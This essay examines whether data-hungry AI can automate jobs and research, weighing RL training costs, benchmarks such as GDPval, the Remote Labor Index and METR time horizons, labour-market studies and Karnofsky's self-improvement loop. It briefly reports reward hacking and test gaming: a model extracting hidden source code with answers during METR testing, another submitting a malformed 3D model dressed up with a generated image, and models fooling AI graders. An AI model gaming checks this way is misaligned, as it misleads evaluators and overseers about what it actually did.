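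Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that computing power adds $2,400 to the cost of each task. The estimate assumes five training runs at $480 each, with the model making 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens per run at $15 per million tokens. Mechanize has an interest in a high figure because it sells environments and wants laboratories to buy better ones, and $15 is probably more than a developer pays to run its own model.

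If the estimate is right, each task costs between $2,600 and $4,400, including the price of the task itself. The $20 million in the invented example would buy roughly 4,500 to 7,700 tasks, and the model would attempt each one 320 times. That would be a great deal of practice at any one part of a job, but nobody has shown that it is enough to learn a whole job.

Money is unlikely to be the main limit on automating common jobs. The blogger Zvi, in *You Better Mechanize*, quotes the company's description of its market, which puts American workers' pay at around $18 trillion a year. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year. American workers earn $1 billion in about half an hour, averaged over every hour of the year. Even if developers could capture only a small part of those wages, they could afford much more practice than they were buying.

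Quality is harder to get than quantity. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task, for example by looking up the solution. One founder said that finding experts to write tasks wasn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work was. Each environment also needs a grader that can recognize good work, which is fairly easy to build for a spreadsheet but much harder for a condolence letter.

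### Does practice at one job help with the next?

The invented examples so far have mostly assumed that the model needs 1,000 times as much practice as a person to learn each new skill. This is probably their least realistic assumption, because a developer doesn't start from nothing for each job. Language models first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict an enormous variety of text, and later skills build on that.

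Chollet agreed with Patel in 2024 that larger models learn from fewer examples because they have "more reusable building blocks", but he thought this helped only when the new material resembled the old. Patel's counterexample was a Google model that used a dictionary and a grammar book to learn to translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers. Chollet assumed that the model had reused a suitable template from its training data, but even if he was right, it could translate the language.

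Suppose pretraining costs $5 billion and cuts the practice needed for each further job from 1,000 times a person's to ten times. Learning the next job then costs $200,000, so it becomes worth automating the 50-person team, which cost $1 million to train. The developer also has to recover the $5 billion, which equals the cost of training 250,000 people at $20,000 each. That number is large for one occupation but small for a large economy. Broad training can therefore make more small jobs worth automating, even if the system still learns much less efficiently than a person.

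Patel sees a contradiction here. In the essay that Grilo reposted, he wrote that if models could pick up new skills easily, laboratories wouldn't need to buy them practice with Excel and web browsers, since people don't go through special training for every program they might use. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, had told Patel a week earlier that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". One of Barber and Denain's interviewees also said that training on mathematics doesn't transfer well to other abilities.

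Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalize as the range of tasks grows, just as language models did when they were trained on broader text. He says laboratories don't buy environments to cover every skill one by one. He recalled that GPT-1, an early OpenAI model trained on a narrow body of fiction, did poorly on other kinds of text, while GPT-2, trained on a broad sample of the internet, began to do things nobody had taught it, such as roughly continuing the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices.

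The purchases don't settle the question. Even a model that could learn Excel on the job would do better to learn it once in training than separately for each customer, and Patel accepts this for common tools. A better test, suggested by a reader on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, is whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster without further training. If they do, the price of automating each new job should keep falling. Otherwise, developers will have to keep paying to cover less common tasks one at a time.

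### Which work each argument covers

Amortization and its critics are mostly right about different kinds of work:

| Kind of work | Best argument |
|---|---|
| Many people do it the same way and the results are easy to check, such as routine bookkeeping | Amortization: expensive practice becomes cheap per worker |
| It depends on local knowledge that is in writing, such as maintaining a company's software | Amodei's: the model can read what it needs |
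| It depends on local knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a host's taste in edits | Patel's: the worker has to learn on the job |
| Few people do it, or it changes faster than developers retrain | Chollet's and Patel's, unless broad training makes each new skill cheap |
| It is physical and varies from place to place, such as housework | Patel's: developers have to collect data in home after home |

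Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, would draw the line differently. In their economic model, any work that people can reduce to a measurement becomes cheap to automate, however prestigious it was or however much training it required. Experts contribute by turning their own know-how into training data, which would move some of the knowledge in the table's third row into the second.

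Catalini and colleagues expect the limit on automation to be the time people have to check the results, and they worry about work that machines can do almost for free but that is too expensive to verify. This is a theoretical prediction, but it fits environment builders' reports that grading is difficult.

A data-hungry system could plausibly take over most of the hours people spend on desk work. It is less likely to be able to do most jobs by itself, and automating "most work" in the sense of OpenAI's charter would be harder still if that includes physical work. Amodei made a similar distinction about software. A model that writes 90% of the code is far from one that cuts demand for engineers by 90%, because the engineers can move on to other parts of the job or to new work.

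But the long tail protects fewer jobs than it seems to, because employers can reorganize the work. Suppose five clerks each spend 80% of their time on tasks common to every office and 20% on tasks specific to their company. A model that learned nothing about the company could still do the common tasks, and one clerk could do the rest. This works only if the employer can separate the two kinds of task. A clerk may notice that an invoice looks wrong because she has entered that supplier's invoices for ten years. If the model enters them from now on, her replacement won't gain that experience.

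## What does the evidence from real work show?

By late 2026 researchers had two kinds of evidence on whether AI can take over paid work. Some had given models samples of real jobs and compared the results with professionals' work. Others had studied how many firms use AI, who loses work to it and whether programmers finish more software with it.

Models do superbly on some of the tests and fail nearly all of others, and the effects on the economy are smaller than the best scores would suggest. There are at least four possible explanations, and each should leave a different trace:

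| Explanation | What you would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Missing skill | The model keeps failing at one kind of task, even with clear instructions and all the information it needs |
| Poor learning on the job | The model does well on self-contained tasks but doesn't improve after months with one employer |
| Low reliability | The model succeeds at a task on one attempt and fails at it on the next |
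| Slow adoption | The model does the work well in tests, but few firms use it |

Poor learning on the job is the explanation most relevant to the dispute between the two conceptions of AGI. A model may also lack a skill because it learns slowly and its developer hasn't given it enough practice, but in that case more practice should teach it the skill.

### GDPval

OpenAI built a test that comes close to its charter's standard of "economically valuable work". *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) covers 44 occupations in which people work mostly on computers, drawn from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, of which OpenAI published 220. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker has to prepare a price quote in Excel and look up the international standards it must meet.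 The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

The grading is blind. Epoch AI explains that an expert in the field sees the task and two unlabelled deliverables, one from a model and one from a professional, and picks the better one or calls it a tie. By February 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had won 60% of these comparisons and tied another 14%, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

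Later models do better on the published tasks, but perhaps not on new ones. Mercor, a company that sells expert-made data to AI laboratories, lists scores on the published tasks beside scores on its own extended version:

| Model | Published tasks | Mercor's extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
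| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

Every model scores 13 to 27 points lower on the extended version. Mercor may have written harder tasks, and it doesn't explain its method on the leaderboard. If the new tasks were harder for every model by about the same amount, the models' order would stay roughly the same, but Fable 5 goes from last to first. Developers have had a year to train on tasks like the published ones, so some of the high scores may reflect familiarity with the test.

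A low score can also reflect how long a model keeps working. Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of GDPval and found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of head-to-head comparisons. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol. Astra beat Sol easily at unfamiliar games, so it seems unlikely that it had lost the ability to write reports, and it may just have stopped too soon.

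GDPval doesn't test whether a model can learn on the job. For each task, the model gets the relevant files and instructions, answers once, and gets no feedback. A model could do well at all 1,320 tasks and still be unable to learn which of a firm's clients want a phone call before they get a quote.

### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from projects that clients had already paid for. The researchers collected 550 projects from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and kept 240. A project might involve animating an advertisement, arranging a song for particular instruments or drawing floor plans. The median project cost the client $200 and took the freelancer 11.5 hours, though a few very long projects raise the average time to 28.9 hours. The researchers left out work that requires physical labour or talking to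 the client (Scale Labs, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*).

Three evaluators compare the model's work with the freelancer's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. It was 2.5% for the best system at launch in October 2025, and 4.17% for Claude Opus 4.6 a few months later. By July 2026, GPT-5.5 had reached 6.25%, Opus 4.8 8.33% and Fable 5 15.8%.

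Better working conditions account for part of this sixfold rise. Brand and Burnham report that models in the first round had one hour per project and little of the software a designer would use. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that a model now has up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI agent that criticizes its drafts. Nobody has published results for the older models under these newer conditions.

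Scale Labs also sorted the failures from the first round. About 46% of the failed projects were poor work, such as childish drawings, which suggests a lack of skill. About 36% were incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed shape between two views. These last three problems look more like unreliability, since a person who can draw a house once can usually draw the same house again. The categories overlap, though, and a model may leave a video unfinished because it doesn't know how to make the rest.

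Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried replacing the evaluators with an AI agent. The agent ranked the two models in the trial correctly but scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9% and Opus 4.8 at 18.8%, more than double their scores from human evaluators. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a bathroom in 3D and render it, but it submitted a malformed 3D model with an attractive picture from an image generator. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice the problem, and the AI evaluator, like the agents it judges, is bad at using professional software.

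### Why Opus 4.8 scores 84.5% on one test and 8.3% on the other

Project length doesn't seem to explain why Opus 4.8 does badly on the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, models passed the long ones at least as often as the short ones. Current models can't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

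Poor learning on the job can't explain the difference either, because the Remote Labor Index also supplies everything the worker needs. Both tests compare the model's work with a professional's, so their grading is similar.

The most obvious remaining difference is the kind of work. GDPval mostly requires research and writing, and the model produces a document or a spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index consists largely of work with images, video, audio and 3D models, and AI is much weaker at all of these than at text. Missing skill therefore explains a large part of the gap.

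Unreliability probably also explains some of the failures, since many projects have several parts and a mistake in any one can leave the client dissatisfied. To separate the two explanations, testers could have a model attempt each project ten times. If it always failed at the same projects, that would indicate a missing skill, and if it failed at different ones each time, that would indicate unreliability.

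Models also do badly at some desk work that involves no drawing. APEX-Agents, a test by Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law that each take experts about two hours. The model has to find what it needs among duplicate files and documents from unrelated projects. The best score in February 2026 was 30%, according to Brand and Burnham, though Mercor had revised the tasks to make them harder for models.

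In November 2026 SemiAnalysis released GDPx, a test it hopes will replace GDPval. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish news report, says that the tasks cover 11 fields, from chip design to law, and allow up to eight hours each. In the finance tasks, the agent must find the relevant information among thousands of files. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 12%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law.

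Of all the test results, these scores are the best evidence that models learn badly on the job, because finding your way around thousands of unfamiliar files is a small version of what a new employee does. But they are far from conclusive. The startups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies and gain when models look weak. Safety filters also lowered the scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra, and Astra comes first if you leave out the three fields in which the filters interfered. A model that navigated the files perfectly could still fail by making one mistake in eight hours of work.

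### Time horizons and the cost of unreliability

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to complete half the time, where length is the time a human expert would need. The 80% horizon is the length it is predicted to complete 80% of the time. To estimate both, METR times people on a large set of software tasks, has each model attempt every task about eight times, and fits a curve to the results.

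The 50% and 80% horizons are far apart. METR put GPT-5's at 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). In February 2026 it put Claude Opus 4.6's at 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes. It later lowered the 50% figure to about 12 hours, still more than ten times the 80% figure. From GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, the length of task a model could complete half the time grew much faster than the length it could complete 80% of the time.

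Whether 80% is good enough depends on how quickly someone can check the work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, and a person who finds that the model has failed does the task from scratch. These invented figures give the average time the person spends per task:

| Time to check the model's work | Model succeeds 50% of the time | Model succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 40 minutes | 22 minutes |
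| 45 minutes | 75 minutes | 57 minutes |

If checking is quick, even the 50% model saves a third of the person's time. If checking takes 45 minutes, the 80% model saves almost no time and the 50% model makes the task take longer. This helps explain why companies adopted AI for programming early, since running a program's tests takes much less time than writing the program.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) argues that agents more often struggle to string many steps together than lack the skill for any one of them. That favours low reliability as the explanation for their failures, but the time horizons alone don't prove it. A model that solves every task half the time would have the same 50% horizon as one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, though only the first is unreliable. METR's repeated attempts at tasks could distinguish the two.

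*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update found that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this task length was doubling every 3.6 months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented these results and also added open-ended tasks that no program can grade. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the models did badly on the open-ended tasks. When METR had the models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

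The time horizons describe software and research tasks, and METR warned in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of work. Cheating also makes the horizons harder to interpret. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it caught the model exploiting flaws in the tests more often than any other public model, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

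Models also do worse on tasks that employers didn't choose for a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that its agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, even though the time horizon was by then about a week. The technologist Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark designers pick tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier. He is probably right to blame this selection, but "messier" could mean that the work depends on facts about the company that the agent never learned, or that it calls for judgement the agent doesn't have. OpenAI's success rates can't show which explanation is correct.

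The evidence is more encouraging for shorter written tasks. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI's work on over 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations, collecting more than 60,000 ratings. They found that AI had improved gradually across nearly all of the tasks, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. If missing skills were the main obstacle, you would expect more jumps, because a model would go from useless to good at a task once it acquired the skill. However, the study covers only text tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it leaves out most of the skills AI lacks.

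### Freelancers

You would expect AI to take freelance jobs first. Clients write descriptions that a stranger can follow, so the worker needs little local knowledge, and a client who prefers AI doesn't have to lay anyone off.

Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles, followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers over 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) reports that demand for the work most exposed to language models fell by about 7% after ChatGPT appeared. In those fields, freelancers' education, job history and ratings together became about 7.8% less useful for predicting whom a client would hire, while their hourly rate became more useful. Clients seem to value a freelancer's accumulated skill less now that language models can supply similar skill.

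Raw counts of job postings fell much further. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an analysis of freelance platforms, cites a data firm's finding that postings fell by 32% for writing and 20% for translation in 2025. In the first half of 2026, entry-level projects on Upwork fell by 29.3%. The whole market fell by 19.1%, so a weak economy or clients moving to other platforms may explain much of the drop. But entry-level work fell by about ten points more, and Upwork blamed AI for a decline in contracts worth $500 or less.

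These losses seem to conflict with the Remote Labor Index, whose projects come from the same marketplace and have a median price of $200. The best model can do only 15.8% of them to a professional standard. One reason for the difference is that the index contains little of the writing and translation that AI does best. Another is that it compares AI's work with a professional's, and a client may be happy with something worse that costs nothing. A café owner who used to pay $80 for a poster might now make a mediocre one with ChatGPT in five minutes. An automation rate based on professional quality will therefore underestimate how much work AI displaces.

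Clients may also buy more of other kinds of work. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that projects related to AI had larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, but Huxiu's figures partly support it. The number of contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year, but average pay per contract fell by 13%.

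Freelance work declined before most office jobs did. This could be because local knowledge protects employees, or because firms are slow to change, since it is far easier to stop posting small projects than to reorganize a department. To tell these explanations apart, you would need to study employees whose work requires no local knowledge but whose firms can't easily replace them.

### Firms and young workers

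Firms have taken up AI more slowly than individuals. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* estimates that close to 53% of the population adopted generative AI within three years of its public release. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of firms saying they use AI in a regular US Census Bureau survey rose from 18% to 22% in eight months.

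The survey suggests that adoption is slow, and a model can't replace anyone at a firm that doesn't use it. But the survey counts a two-person bakery the same as a bank, and large firms may matter more for employment. It also doesn't show why 78% of firms don't use AI. A firm that gave up on a model after a month because of its mistakes would give the same answer as a firm that never tried one.

Even so, AI seems to have affected some workers. The Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen study payroll records from many US employers. In an August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In their original 2025 study, older workers in those jobs had not suffered a similar loss. They suggested that AI replaces knowledge from books and courses, which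 is most of what new graduates offer, but not knowledge gained through experience.

If this explanation is right, the findings are the best economic evidence that local learning matters. Models would be taking over the tasks they can do with the skills they already have, and experienced workers would be safe because models can't learn what those workers know.

The rival explanation is that rising interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom, rather than AI, caused most of it. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, during the sharpest rise in US interest rates in decades. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped. A hiring stop hurts young people first because they are the ones looking for jobs. Software development is one of the occupations most exposed to AI and also one of those the hiring slump hit hardest.

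Brynjolfsson and his colleagues addressed this in 2025 by comparing workers in more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, since a shock to the whole firm would affect both groups. This rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation, but a firm could still respond to high interest rates by postponing new software while it keeps hiring warehouse workers. A later fall in interest rates would help distinguish the two explanations, because junior hiring in exposed jobs should recover if high rates had reduced it and stay low if AI had.

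### Programmers

Programming should show AI's effects earlier than other work, because the tools are good, programmers adopted them quickly and the results are easy to test. METR's *June-August 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a trial that METR ran in early 2025, in which experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects. METR randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task, and they took 19% longer on tasks where AI was allowed.

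METR calls the result a snapshot of early-2025 tools in one setting, and much better tools have appeared since. The result still shows that a model can be good at programming without helping a particular programmer. The developers knew their own projects thoroughly and the models did not, which suggests that the models learned poorly on the job. But the developers also had to read and correct what the models wrote, so unreliable output would have slowed them down even if the models had known the projects as well as they did.

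In a more recent study, Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). At the upper figure, programmers would be doing about 2.2 times as much coding for each release as without AI (2.8 ÷ 1.3).

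Slow adoption can't explain the difference between coding and releases, since these programmers were already using the tools. People still have to review the code and decide whether it is ready, which takes longer when the code is less reliable. Models might also lack the skill to judge which features are worth adding. Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves very hard problems but struggles to work out what its user wants. A team with that kind of help could easily write a lot of code it never releases.

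The flat downloads are different, because they depend on the public as well as on the programmers. People may have no use for more software, in which case even a perfect programmer would not have raised downloads, or the new programs may be worse than the old ones. Download numbers alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

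## Does automating science and AI research need efficient learning?

Amortization works worst for research, because a research problem only needs solving once and there are no worked solutions to train on beforehand. A system that could prove a theorem only after seeing thousands of proofs of it would be useless to a mathematician. So if inefficient learning is a serious handicap anywhere, it should be in research.

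Much of the work in research isn't new, though. A biologist studying an unfamiliar protein still reads papers, cleans data, writes code and runs standard statistical tests. Thousands of other projects need the same skills, so a developer can spread the cost of teaching them to a model. The dispute is about the rest of the job, such as choosing a question, having an original idea and interpreting an unexpected result.

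### Automation and invention

In his interview with Patel, Chollet distinguished automation from intelligence and said that a machine could reach any level of skill without intelligence if someone could describe the problem and its solution very precisely. Invention therefore requires intelligence almost by definition, since nobody can describe a solution that doesn't exist yet. The Decoder reports that Chollet's laboratory, NDEA, wants to speed up science with a system that builds a new program for each new problem. Neural networks would suggest promising pieces of the program, a search procedure would assemble them, and the system would keep useful new pieces in a library.

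Patel objected that scientists develop theories by trying slightly different combinations of existing ideas, which might be what a large model does when it fills in the gaps between its training examples. Chollet agreed that this "can absolutely be creative". He also said that people who prove theorems rely heavily on the shapes of proofs they have seen before, as well as on real reasoning. So even on his account, automation and invention differ in degree. He thought language models in 2024 were far too close to the automation end, but he didn't say how much real reasoning a typical discovery needs.

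### PASTA and the growth loop

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, started from the effects of AI rather than the nature of intelligence. In *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021), he described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement" (PASTA), meaning any AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. PASTA could be a collection of systems, in which some write papers, others criticize designs, and "manager" AIs assign the work. He wrote that this century could be the most important in history even without AGI, and that something narrower "would be plenty".

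Karnofsky dropped the requirement that one system be able to do everything, but that doesn't mean he dropped efficient learning. In one of his routes to PASTA, a system first acquires general abilities, such as learning from a textbook, through an enormous amount of trial and error. It then learns a particular science about as efficiently as a person does. Like Astra, such a system would learn inefficiently in training but efficiently in use.

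Karnofsky expects PASTA to cause explosive progress because of a loop:

1. AI systems have ideas, including ideas for better or cheaper AI systems.
2. The improvements let the same budget run more systems.
3. The larger number of systems has more ideas, and the cycle repeats.

Today's computers also help people have ideas, but the feedback loop still depends on human researchers, whose number grows slowly. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post from October 2021, Karnofsky named full automation as the most vulnerable part of his argument. AI might do 99% of what research requires, and the last 1% could hold everything up. For example, it might propose experiments it couldn't run, or run them but be unable to get regulatory approval.

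Suppose a project takes people 100 weeks, and AI does its share instantly:

| Share of the work AI can do | Weeks of human work left | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 | 10 times |
| 99% | 1 | 100 times |
| 100% | 0 | No limit from human labour |

A hundredfold speed-up would happen only once. After that, progress would again depend on how many people could do the last week of each project. Karnofsky accepts this but replies that the loop doesn't have to cover the whole economy. It might be enough for AI to fully automate work on a few things, such as computers, solar panels and the robots that mine and manufacture.

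His argument and Chollet's therefore both depend on whether the last few per cent of research requires efficient learning, which can be tested. If it does, a system that needs a lot of data to learn will speed up research until the work that still needs humans becomes the bottleneck, and then the speed-up will stall. If it doesn't, the loop of AI improving AI could close without AGI in Chollet's sense.

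### Mathematics, where a machine can check the answer

AlphaGo Zero could practise without human games because the rules of Go decide who won. Mathematicians have a similar check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. According to a contributor to the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2025), research groups automatically translated large numbers of problems into Lean, then trained systems on their attempts to solve them, much as AlphaZero learned board games. Later groups taught language models to write Lean directly, so that a model could check its steps as it went.

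Each theorem needs proving only once, but the same checker can grade every proof written in Lean, so the developer spreads the cost of training over all the problems that can be stated in it.

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of AI models on open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues these problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult from the 652 still open. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean within 72 hours, for at most $300 and without internet access. Nobody had solved any of the 68 by August 2026, so models trained before then couldn't have memorized the answers.

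GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other four models tested solved none. Epoch AI also gave Astra further attempts, some with bigger budgets, and it solved five problems at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
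| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made another 172 attempts at the remaining problems and solved none. All the attempts together cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved. So Astra could solve two of the problems easily, but most were far beyond its abilities.

The test may underestimate the models, because writing a proof in Lean can be far more work than finding it. An earlier OpenAI proof about an Erdős problem was 18 pages long, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. The list also changed quickly. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) counted 17 of the 68 problems as solved, with or without AI, many of them in a single OpenAI release.

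### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published mathematical results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results. That is about one family for every 11 problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI said an average result used roughly as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking.

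Only about 42% of the main results came with a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reports from Retraction Watch. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that he expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. The withdrawal rate of three in 722 reflects only the mistakes that people had found so far.

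Sutherland also wanted OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model had failed to solve. That list would help show whether research needs efficient learning. If the model failed mostly on problems that call for a method unlike any in the literature, that would be good evidence for Chollet's view that stored skill has a limit. If the failures were scattered among familiar kinds of problem, unreliability or a small budget would be the likelier cause. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that OpenAI didn't publish its prompts either, so outsiders can't tell how much guidance the model received.

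The release mostly covers one part of mathematical research, proving or disproving statements that someone has already written down. The model may also have posed some of the problems itself. Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected this because some questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that they doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's question about this.

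Lean can't check whether a result is interesting or whether anyone can build on it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved, but couldn't understand the paper. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, though Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he had looked at were better at citing other people's work. Even so, Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

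None of this proves that efficient learning is unnecessary in mathematics. Astra has a great deal of stored skill, but it also learns unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people, and it could work on the Erdős problems for up to three days with a checker correcting it. Either stored skill or efficient learning could explain its successes. To test which does, a developer could give the same Lean practice to a model that does badly on ARC-AGI-3 and see whether it solves the same problems.

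### When the answer comes back slowly

Most sciences have no equivalent of Lean. Suppose a system needs 100,000 graded attempts to become good at some kind of research. If a computer grades each attempt in a minute, one machine can grade them all in about 69 days. If each attempt is a laboratory experiment that takes a month, one laboratory would need more than 8,000 years, and a thousand laboratories more than eight years.

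Learning efficiency matters far more in the second case. A system that could learn the same thing from 100 experiments would need one laboratory for about eight years, or 100 laboratories for a month. Running more copies of the data-hungry system doesn't help here unless someone also builds more laboratories.

Karnofsky suggested getting around part of the problem by training AIs as judges. One might learn from citation records to recognize original papers, and another might learn to spot errors. The judges could then grade a third AI as it learned to write original and correct papers. This would speed up practice at work that can be done on paper. But the third AI might learn to get high grades from the judges without doing good science, as models already do with badly designed graders, and a judge can't establish the result of an experiment that hasn't been run. Karnofsky accepts that waiting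 for real experiments could slow PASTA down a lot.

### AI research

AI research falls between the two cases. A program can time a piece of code in seconds, but a company may have to train a large model to find out whether a new neural network design works at scale. AI's contribution is easiest to see in the code. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before Anthropic previewed its coding agent. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.) But code is only one input to research, and a team can produce much more of it without learning much more.

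In September 2026, Anthropic tried to measure research more directly and reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. If those models tend to overrate or underrate AI's share, the 26% is off by an unknown amount, although a constant bias would matter less for the trend. The figure covers the full range of Anthropic's research work, but it doesn't show whether the remaining 74% is routine work that Claude will soon take over or the work of deciding what to try next.

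OpenAI made a narrower claim. In *Research acceleration*, also from September, it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition leaves out choosing the problem, which Chollet would expect to be the hardest part, and people still direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security, a technology news site, reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. Even so, OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. A chart from OpenAI that Willison reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August.

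In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on complete research projects. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results. Of the three measures, this one comes closest to PASTA because it includes deciding what the results mean. But it covers only two cases, and authors may judge a rival paper on their own question harshly.

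The pattern fits a remark made by many researchers, including the mathematician Terence Tao, that AI agents contribute to research on their own but pick only the low-hanging fruit. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty of METR, takes up this observation and compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. Someone who counted only the apples the robot picked would overestimate how soon it could clear the tree.

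### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that if a machine could design better machines, an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Chollet disputed that conclusion in 2017. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues argue in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that even full automation of AI research might not cause an explosion, because ideas get harder to find.

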